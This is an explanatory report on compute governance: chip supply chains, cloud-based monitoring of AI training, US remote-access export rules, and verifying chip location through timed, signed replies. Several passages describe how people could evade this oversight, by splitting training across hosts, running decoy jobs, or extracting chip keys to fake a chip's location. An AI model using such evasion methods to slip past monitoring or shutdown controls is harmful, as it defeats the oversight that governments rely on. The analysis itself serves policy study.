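# Private companies that control the infrastructure AI safety measures depend on

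## What AI safety measures need, and which companies supply it

AI safety measures are the rules, checks and technical controls that governments and developers use to try to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Many work only if a private company carries them out, because private companies design the chips, own the data centres and run the networks that AI needs. For example, on 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to run Nvidia software to prove where its chips are. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies that rent out mainly AI chips.

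An AI chip is a processor built for AI calculations, and training a large model takes thousands of them running for weeks or months. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Compute attracts regulators because it depends on physical chips that come from known factories, draw power and sit in buildings, whereas anyone can copy code and data at almost no cost.

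### Seeing, verifying and stopping

A safety measure may need a company to monitor how customers train and use AI, to verify someone else's claims about chips or the work done on them, or to cut off or shut down a system. Each task needs different equipment, and often a different company.

Monitoring AI requires access to the computers it runs on. The company that hosts them knows who the customer is, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and how much power and network traffic they use. It does not automatically know what the chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges that power readings and similar outside signs would probably not expose a training run that a well-funded state wanted to hide, though temporary access to the code would help. Monitoring a finished model in use is also hard, because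 the monitor has to know about every copy. The paper's most promising solution is to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) locked inside one closely monitored data centre.

Inspectors can verify where chips are by visiting a data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Location can also be checked remotely if a chip answers messages from servers in known places, because the delay in its replies limits how far away it can be. The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and anyone who extracts that key can make a chip in one country appear to be in another. A government that cannot send inspectors therefore has to trust the chip's maker to have protected the key.

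Verifying claims about what chips have been doing requires what Scher and Thiergart describe as compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its jobs, a verifier re-runs a sample of them in a facility that both sides trust, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a forbidden training run. For example, a hypothetical site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. If an agreement caps training runs at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the verifier must account for more than two thirds of the site's work to rule out a breach. Three such sites, each with a quarter of its hours unexplained, would each pass inspection individually but could together run a job of more than twice the limit. Training spread over many sites is becoming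 more practical, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

Stopping an AI system requires control over something it cannot run without, a way to deliver the order, and a list of where copies are running. A hosting company can suspend an account or cut the power. A chipmaker could, in principle, design chips that stop working unless it renews their licence. A network operator can disconnect a machine, but the machine keeps computing. A hosting company that shuts down every copy in its own data centres does not stop copies elsewhere, so a stop order can only reach copies that someone has found.

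Some limits on chips work without anyone sending a command. One design that Scher and Thiergart favour would give a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to each other but very slow links to the outside. The outside links could carry a model's answers but would be too slow for the group to join a larger training run. Someone still has to build in the restriction and check that it stays in place.

### The supply chain, layer by layer

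The supply chain for AI chips begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands, after decades of work, sells machines that use it. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and competitors have struggled to equal its production skill. Those chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and placed right beside the processor to feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and SK Hynix was the leader in 2025.

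Chip designers decide what a chip can do and usually leave the manufacturing to other companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of all AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. A designer also keeps some control over its chips after selling them. It writes their firmware, the low-level software that runs them, and holds the signing key, the secret number used to prove that an update is genuine.

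New chip features also spread quickly. Epoch AI found that total AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, roughly 70% of the world's stock is less than a year old, and even if the stock only doubled each year, half of it would be new. A safeguard that Nvidia built into every new chip could therefore cover a large part of the world's compute within two or three years, without anyone modifying the old chips.

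It would cover much less of China. Companies other than Nvidia held about two thirds of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Measured by rated computing power, Huawei had already become the country's main source in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But Chinese companies owned only slightly more than 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing that they rent abroad.

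Cloud companies buy the chips, house them and rent them out. The five largest American owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google had about a quarter of the world total. Of the five, only Meta is not a major cloud company, and it uses its chips itself. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent almost all the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon.

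A cloud company that also develops AI would have a conflict of interest as a monitor. Google designs chips, rents them to developers including Anthropic, and trains its own Gemini models, so it would have to monitor both a competitor and itself. Monitoring only the best-known developers would also not be enough. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI labs, although their share is growing.

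Networks carry data and, if needed, the order to stop an AI system. Large data centres connect by fibre-optic cable, usually through more than one carrier, and no company dominates that business the way ASML dominates lithography. Satellite links matter for machines that cables do not reach, such as drones and equipment on ships or at remote sites. SpaceX is far ahead in satellite links, since its Starlink network has more working satellites than all other operators combined. SpaceX also develops AI, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* counts SpaceXAI among five of the world's top AI developers.

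The table matches the jobs to these companies. The times for verification are based on Scher and Thiergart. The other times are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because hardly anyone has yet had to make such a replacement.

| Job | Companies it relies on | What could replace them, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| See training and use | The host: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave | Inspectors, at once if they have physical access. A rival cloud company cannot look into the host's machines |
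| Verify where a chip is | The chip's designer, most often Nvidia | Inspectors and cameras, at once with access. An add-on security processor, perhaps under two years. Most other technical methods, years |
| Verify what chips have done | The host for its records, the designer for secure hardware | A data centre that both sides trust for re-running jobs, years |
| Stop a running system | The host; for remote machines, the network or satellite operator | Nobody at short notice, short of entering the building. A new cable carrier, weeks to months. A new satellite network, years |
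| Cut off the supply of new chips | ASML, TSMC, the memory makers, Nvidia | For memory or chip design, years. For ASML or TSMC, probably a decade or more |

Export controls, in the last row, are laws that require a government licence to send listed goods such as advanced chips abroad. Unlike the measures in the other rows, they have force because of dependence on a single company, since a buyer who loses access to ASML has no other supplier. The same dependence leaves everyone exposed if ASML itself is out of action.

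### Why market share understates dependence

Market share is a fair guide to dependence when buyers can switch suppliers. If a company with 30% of a market closes, customers lose at most 30% of supply, and its rivals soon make up part of that. But when a product needs several inputs and none can replace another, the scarcest input limits output, whatever its price. A factory with enough processors for a million units but enough memory for only 100,000 will ship 100,000. A supplier that accounts for a few per cent of a chip's cost can therefore hold up production of every chip that needs its input.

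The usual measures of concentration miss dependence on a sole supplier. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to build a network of who supplies, funds and works with whom in AI. It then calculates the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure used by competition authorities that sums the squares of every company's share. The index for computing and hardware was 0.054, about what a market of 18 equal companies would produce and well below the level that begins to concern authorities. But the shares are of documented relationships rather than sales, and the calculation treats every relationship as equal, so a contract with one of thirty resellers counts as much as a contract with the only company that can make a particular part.

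A different calculation in the same study comes closer. It ranks companies by how far upstream they are, meaning how much others build on what they supply. TSMC ranks first, but it is not among the 15 companies with the most connections, a list led by Google and Nvidia. ASML is not among the leaders on either measure. The study started its search from 36 model developers, so it covers the far end of the chain less thoroughly. Being upstream also doesn't make a company irreplaceable. Several neoclouds rank just below TSMC, and a customer could do without any one of them. The map does show that the best-known companies are not the ones that others depend on most deeply.

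Dependence is also harder to see when competitors share a supplier. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may all depend on one cloud company or one chip supplier. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia, Google and Amazon design competing chips but all use TSMC to manufacture them.

A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system. Spare suppliers protect against it only if they fail independently. If any one of three hosts can carry out a safety measure, and each is out of action one day in twenty, all three will be out together one day in 8,000 on average if their outages are independent. But if all three also rely on the same firmware supplier, and its faults disable them one day in a hundred, the measure fails about one day in a hundred, and adding a fourth host hardly changes that.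 This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards meant to be independent.

Whether a company is a single point of failure depends on what it is needed for. If Google's cloud closed, the world would lose about a quarter of its AI compute, a serious but partial loss. But Google is the only company that can switch off a model that runs solely in its data centres.

### How a supplier can fail a safety measure

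Sometimes a company could supply a safety measure but refuses. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Nvidia rejected a proposal to put remote off-switches in exported chips, insisting that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argued that such a switch would give hackers a way in. That danger is real, at least if one secret unlocks every chip. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to refuse, since foreign customers have good reason to avoid a chip that someone in another country can turn off. Nvidia now insists on location checks for some customers, so its willingness to supply one safety measure is poor evidence of whether it will supply another.

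In other cases the company is willing to act but cannot. An outage may take down its control system, or it may lack the information it needs. For example, a host may be unable to tell training from other work, and Nvidia cannot locate a Huawei chip. These failures are easy to overlook because they stay hidden until somebody needs the measure.

The third possibility is that the company or its equipment serves someone else's interests, or the company's own. A government with legal power over the company may order it to use its controls for purposes unrelated to AI safety. Someone who steals a signing key can send out false updates that chips will accept as genuine. The company may also favor its own AI business, for instance by enforcing a rule more strictly against a rival than against itself. Outsiders may be unable to tell this from a safety measure working as intended.

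Remedies for one risk can worsen another. A law can deal with refusal by requiring the company to operate its switch when the government orders it to, but this also makes the switch more useful to anyone who takes control of that government or of the key. Extra suppliers help when one breaks down, but each is another party that an attacker could bribe or hack. Marciniak, writing about human rights in the European Union, sees the greatest risk where a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. A safety measure is important from the start, and its provider is often hard to replace. Lawmakers can do more about opacity and the lack of review, by requiring the company to record when it used its controls and on whose orders, and by giving an outside body the power to check.

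## Monitoring AI development through cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies play a role in AI regulation similar to the one banks play in financial regulation. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records of payments, report suspicious ones and freeze accounts when the law requires it. The paper starts from the problem that governments learn about the training of advanced models mostly from the developers, who have growing reasons to leave things out. The companies that rent out the chips are a second source. Few companies can host such training, and each typically serves several developers, so a regulator would deal with only a handful of firms.

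### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

The proposal gives a cloud company four roles. As a securer, it protects the model's weights and the developer's code from theft, with guards and locks at the data centre, up-to-date firmware and firewalls. As a record keeper, it stores information on who used how much computing power, and when. As a verifier, it checks customers' claims, for instance by finding out whether a customer who declared several small training runs is really carrying out one large one. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws a customer's access to chips.

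Cloud companies already do most of the record keeping for billing. They can hold the records until a regulator has legal grounds to request them, for example to find out who built a system that caused an accident. Verification takes more effort. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activity and continuous monitoring for the riskiest, and they compare the spot checks to selective tax audits.

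They also want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A government may order a cut-off based on its own intelligence, without any finding by the host. A breach found by the host may call for a milder response, such as a report to the regulator, a fine or a smaller allowance of chips. The host could also enforce some rules before training starts, by refusing to supply enough chips for a run above a legal limit until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

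Some of these measures are much more practical than others. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and account suspension as highly feasible, since companies already do both. They think ordinary cloud security is probably good enough to stop opportunistic thieves if customers do their part, but not persistent, well-funded experts. To switch off one dangerous model without interrupting the customer's other work, a cloud company would currently need to look at the customer's code or data.

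### What the host can and cannot see

A developer that trains its own model usually rents machines and runs its own software on them. The host can see the rental details, power use and network traffic, as well as how the customer pays, which machines develop faults and how busy each chip is. Heim and colleagues think a host could probably tell from this data, without reading anything confidential, whether a large job is training a model or serving one to users, and how many operations it has used.

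Workload classification means working out what type of job is running. In the standard form of training, thousands of chips process different pieces of data at the same time, then combine their results before starting the next step. This produces heavy traffic between the chips at regular intervals for weeks, with occasional bursts to storage when the system saves a copy of the model. A model that serves the public runs as many separate copies, each on a fairly small group of chips, and the load rises and falls with the time of day.

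That difference is less clear than it was in 2024. Heim and colleagues judged classification likely to work for large-scale pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of that work is generating answers, so from the outside it can look like serving users. A customer could also run decoy jobs to disguise its activity. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem.

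A cloud company cannot tell what data a model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, and customers pay for this privacy. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes the protections that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer. Amazon and Microsoft let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. All three companies also sell confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed-off part of the hardware so that even the cloud company's staff cannot read it while the machine is working on it. To maintain such a machine, Amazon's engineers can use only a short list of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

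Confidential computing might eventually help regulators too. Sealed hardware can sign a statement about the program it has run, so a developer could prove, without showing anyone the model, that it had run a required test. Heim and colleagues think this needs more research and development before hosts can offer it for AI oversight.

### Counting operations

A host can estimate the computing that went into a training run by multiplying four numbers:

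operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most a chip can do according to its specifications. Utilisation is the share of that speed the job actually achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

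20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. The training run in the example used six times the European threshold and about 60% of the Californian one. The same chips would pass the European threshold after two weeks and the Californian one after 145 days.

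Both laws leave developers to count the operations themselves. A host could check the result, but its billing records show only how many chips the customer used and for how many days. If the host assumes that the chips ran at full speed the whole time, it gets an upper limit of 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is over the Californian threshold even though the real total is under it. Measurements of how busy the chips were would give a closer estimate. The host also needs to know what kind of numbers the job used, because many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Billing records can therefore show that a customer stayed below the threshold if its highest possible total is below it, but they cannot prove that a customer crossed it.

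A customer can also stay below a threshold at every host while exceeding it in total. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips from each of two cloud companies for the same 90 days. Each company counts 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but together they have supplied 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither company can detect this from its own records. Heim and colleagues therefore want hosts to report in a standard form, so that someone can combine the figures.

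Whoever adds up the computing used by the two accounts has to know that they belong to the same developer, which may be hard if different subsidiaries opened them. Even then, the total would only give the regulator a reason to ask, because the developer might have trained two separate models, each below the threshold. Hosts would also need to keep their records for some time, since both laws count later training of the same model. A developer could do the pre-training with one company and the reinforcement learning with another several months later.

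### From the 2023 order to the 2026 remote-access rule

The United States once planned to make its cloud companies keep and report such records, but only for foreign customers. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require the companies to report foreign customers who trained AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published a draft rule. It would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, as banks do in know-your-customer checks, and to report each relevant training run along with the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

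President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The draft rule was also based on an executive order from Trump's first term, so the revocation did not automatically end it, but Lu still described it as a draft in autumn 2025. Even if the rule had taken effect, it would not have covered most of the leading developers, because they are American. Heim and colleagues had wanted the government to extend it to domestic customers who rent enough computing to train the most advanced models.

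The rule that did take effect addresses a different problem: a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a data centre outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), greatly narrows that exception. It came into force on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

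The rule requires a licence from anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain customers a significant amount of computing power. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking.

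The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later takes on a Chinese company above the limit, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. Data centres with such customers when the rule starts have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will decide applications case by case.

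Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This know-your-customer rule requires more than a name and a payment card. For example, a customer registered in Singapore may belong to a holding company elsewhere whose parent is in Shenzhen. The rule also covers indirect access, so a host that sells computing to a reseller must consider the reseller's customers.

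The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the limit. At 40% utilisation, they would need more than a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than the European and Californian thresholds were meant for.

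A host can check this limit from its rental contracts, because the limit applies to the capacity a customer can use, not the operations the customer has performed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit covers a single data centre or "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. A customer that rented 700 of these chips from each of two unconnected companies would seem to stay below the limit at both, which repeats the problem of split records on a smaller scale.

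An exemption for commercial recommender systems will be harder to apply. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose what to show their users. A large one can occupy thousands of chips, and the cloud company cannot tell from the bill whether the customer is training a recommender or a language model. It will have to take the customer's word for it or obtain more access than it normally has.

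The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if reports are filed. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), and whoever exports or transfers the chips has to file them, according to Morrison Foerster. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor has to wait for.

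Most of what Heim and colleagues proposed has not been done. The rule does not require hosts to count operations or report American developers' training runs, and it focuses more on where a customer's parent company is based than on whether the customer's model is safe. The government may also be divided over enforcing it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it, according to the Bureau's press release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, takes this as a sign that the Commerce Department, which handles the licences, had resisted publication to the end.

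### Hosts with a reason not to look

A cloud company is a useful second source of information about a developer only if the two are independent, and often they are not. Some hosts, like Google, train their own models, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own stakes in developers that rent from them. Heim and colleagues address part of this problem, arguing that a developer with its own data centres should not escape the rules by labelling the work as internal or by failing to list itself as a customer.

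That would bring Google's own training within the rules, but Google would still write the report on Gemini, and the proposal was meant to fix unreliable self-reporting. For companies that host their own training, a regulator would need an outside auditor with access to the job records and hardware measurements.

Another reason for independent hosts to be reluctant is that the customers they might report are paying them. Renting 20,000 chips for 90 days comes to 43 million chip-hours, or $86 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. A company the size of Amazon could afford to lose that contract, but a neocloud with two or three large customers might not survive the loss.

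Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is an extreme example. It used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing to Chinese technology companies, TechSpot reports. Dropping those customers would have meant giving up much of its business, so a government could hardly have expected Megaspeed to volunteer doubts about them. The rentals do not in themselves prove wrongdoing, because the Bureau's earlier opinions put remote access outside export controls, although the new rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about the legality of past arrangements.

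Heim and colleagues would use the law to deal with reluctance. If every cloud company has the same duties, a customer turned away by one cannot simply go to another. They consider adoption by many countries essential, since developers could otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest. They concede that oversight might make American cloud companies less attractive abroad, especially to foreign governments, but they expect little effect on competition overall because the duties would concern only customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

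The November rule gives the United States some power over foreign hosts without other countries' agreement. A data centre that loses access to new American chips soon falls behind because the world's computing capacity is growing so quickly. The threat of losing access is weaker against a company that already has all the chips it needs, and weaker still if the company can replace them with Huawei's.

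### Privacy and constitutional objections

A cloud company that could read its customers' code and data would be a far better monitor, but such access also faces the strongest legal objections. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Cloud companies are private, but Lu argues that a court might treat one as an agent of the government if the company searches customers' data only because a regulation requires it to.

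The customer would also have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the American third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation for information they give to a business, such as the telephone numbers they dial. Lu thinks the doctrine may well cover figures on computing use, which the host needs to run its service. It is much less likely to cover data that a customer has encrypted, since the customer deliberately tried to keep the host out. Hosts could ask customers to agree to inspection in their terms of service, but whether that counted as consent would depend on how clear and specific the terms were.

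Lu also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what the government can force a company to say. A duty to report plain facts, such as hours of computing, would probably survive a legal challenge, but a duty to give an opinion is less likely to. The 2024 draft rule would have required hosts to report models with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, but it didn't settle who would determine those capabilities or how, and usage data doesn't show whether a model has them. Lu argues that an order to write software for decrypting customers' data would also be compelled speech, because code is a form of expression. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone, but the FBI found another way in and dropped the case before the courts settled the point.

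The argument about speech looks like the weaker of the two. Decryption software performs a function as well as expressing something, and governments routinely regulate what products do. The argument about searches is harder to rebut, at least for customers who hold their own keys.

Heim and colleagues answer the privacy objection by keeping their scheme narrow. It would apply only to the few companies that rent enough computing power to develop or run the most advanced models, not to individuals or small firms. They note that data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR protect people and place fewer limits on information about companies. Cloud companies would give governments totals without names, and would disclose detailed records only if a law or a warrant required it. They accept that the risk of misuse or government overreach remains and that lawmakers must weigh it.

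This is a good answer for usage figures but a less convincing one for the contents of a training run, and Lu makes nearly the same distinction. A developer's methods are valuable secrets even if privacy law does not protect them, and the training data may include personal information about millions of people who were never cloud customers.

Usage figures alone, however, do not show what kind of data a model is trained on. The 2023 executive order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. At 40% utilisation, the 750 chips from the earlier example would reach it in less than four days. Many ordinary jobs use that much computing, so usage figures would not distinguish the biological model from the rest, and the host cannot see the training data. Until developers can use sealed hardware to prove facts such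 as what data they trained on, a regulator has to rely on what they choose to disclose or give someone the legal power to inspect the workloads.

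## Verifying where AI chips are through the company that makes them

A cloud company can report on the customers in its own data centre, but not on chips diverted before they got there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Location verification could expose some of this smuggling by checking regularly that each exported chip is still roughly where its buyer said it would be.

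The main technical proposals for locating AI chips measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message. They do not rely on GPS because data-centre chips normally lack satellite-navigation receivers, and GPS signals are weak indoors and fairly easy to fake. The chip's response has to include proof of which chip sent it, so the method depends on the company that made the chip.

### Timing a signed reply

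The check uses a server in a known and secure place, often called a landmark server, and a pair of linked numbers called keys. The chip has held the private key since manufacture and never reveals it. Anyone may have the public key, which can confirm that a message came from a device holding the private one. The check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
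2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that the right chip signed the right number.
4. The server turns the delay into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance or reuse an old one. The last step is simple arithmetic:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

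Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. The server's timing measurement does not separate these delays from the travel time, so the distance limit is calculated as if there were none. An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is by slowing the reply, but cannot make it look nearer, because nothing can speed up the signal in the fibre.

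The 1,000 km figure assumes fibre all the way. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km a second, which is why some financial traders use chains of microwave towers. A smuggler with such a link could be 1,500 km away and still answer within 10 milliseconds. It would be expensive and hard to hide, but a cautious verifier would use 1,500 km.

Whether the method is precise enough depends on how far the server is from China. Suppose a buyer says that its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island province of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre and 13 by radio. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan. Hanoi, in northern Vietnam, is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds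 to show that the chip was not in China, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that.

Extra servers narrow the area where the chip could be, since it must be within range of all of them, but they do not remove the network delays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. For many purposes, knowing the country is enough. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants any exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

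### What a passed check leaves open

A quick, correct reply shows that something holding the chip's private key was within a certain distance at that moment, but not who was using the chip or what for. Megaspeed's Chinese customers rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and those chips could have passed every location check.

A missing reply is harder to interpret, because chips break, technicians disconnect machines, and whole sites lose their network connection. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and 1% of them are out of contact on an ordinary day. If someone removes 50, the number out of contact rises from about 100 to about 150, which ordinary faults could also cause. The difference becomes clear over time. If nearly all repairs take less than two weeks, most chips that have been out of contact for a month have been scrapped, stored or stolen.

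By then the stolen chips may be running in China. The verifier would know which chips had disappeared and where they were last seen, but not where they are now, because it locates chips by timing their responses and these chips don't respond. Location verification is therefore better at showing that a buyer has lost chips than at finding them, and it doesn't stop them from working. It may be most useful as a deterrent, since the buyer on record has to explain the loss and may get no more chips, but that does little to deter a shell company that never planned a second order.

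### The maker as the root of trust

To check a signature, the server needs to know which public keys belong to real chips. The maker provides this information by issuing a certificate for each chip, which links the chip's identity to its public key and is signed with the maker's own key. Nvidia is the root of trust for its chips, meaning that the chain of signatures starts with Nvidia.

Nvidia also signs the firmware, including the code that proves a chip's identity. It runs the system that collects the replies in its own location service, and it knows which customers bought which chips. A government that used this service would rely on Nvidia at nearly every step.

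The damage from a leaked key depends on which key it is. With the private key of a single chip, a smuggler could run the chip in China while an ordinary computer in Malaysia answered the challenges. The smuggler has the chip and can take it apart, which is the hardest situation for a chip designer to defend against. Academic researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from processors built to protect them, often by tampering with the hardware. But each key hides only one chip, so a smuggler hiding a thousand chips would have to extract a thousand keys, which would be slow unless the chips shared a flaw that made extraction quick.

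A leak of the key that signs the certificates would be much worse. Whoever had it could forge certificates for chips that do not exist and answer for them from anywhere, so a data centre could replace every chip it had sold on with a fictitious one. Nvidia would have to cancel the key and issue new certificates, and until then nobody could rely on the old ones. A thief with the firmware key could make real chips misreport their identity or stop working.

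Nvidia has lost signing keys before. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into the company and leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, along with their keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some software signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware. These were not the keys that identify AI chips, which Nvidia has strong reasons to guard more closely.

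Someone who can edit the maker's records can falsify a chip's location without stealing a key. Nobody will look for a chip that the database wrongly places in Johor, and an honest data centre may lose its supply if the database wrongly lists a chip as missing. Nvidia, like a cloud company, has a commercial reason not to scrutinise its customers too closely, and a diversion it misses may never be discovered. Senators of both parties pressed Huang on this kind of problem when they asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

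### Who could check Nvidia

The US Commerce Department could run its own landmark servers and challenge the chips directly. It would need the chips' certificates, but it would then have its own measurements and records. Nvidia could no longer overlook a failed check, though the department would still have to trust Nvidia's keys and firmware.

Nvidia's location service is available as an open-source project, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Outsiders can therefore read code that runs on a customer's machines, but they cannot confirm from this that the firmware underneath reports accurate data or that the company's records are correct.

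The most independent check is to visit the data centre, where an inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. Suppose the records list 10,000 chips at a site and 500 of them are gone. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips picked at random from the records will find at least one missing about 95% of the time, since the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or just under 5%. If only 100 are gone, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same confidence. The inspector should also send each sampled chip a challenge on the spot, because serial number labels are easy to fake.

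Such visits also check the maker. If inspectors regularly find the chips where the database shows them, the database is probably reliable. NVIDIA already visits customers after delivery and says it will continue, but inspectors who are checking the maker have to work for someone else.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool that data-centre operators could choose to install. Martin reports that operators can use it to see all their chips in one place, monitor faults, and confirm cryptographically that the chips are genuine. It estimates the chips' location by combining data that servers report about themselves with the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

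At the launch, Nvidia said the software could only read information, not change a chip's settings or how it works. It added that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Outsiders can at least partly test the statement about the software by reading the published code, but they have to take the statement about the chips largely on trust. Nvidia confirmed the tool could indicate which country a chip is in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

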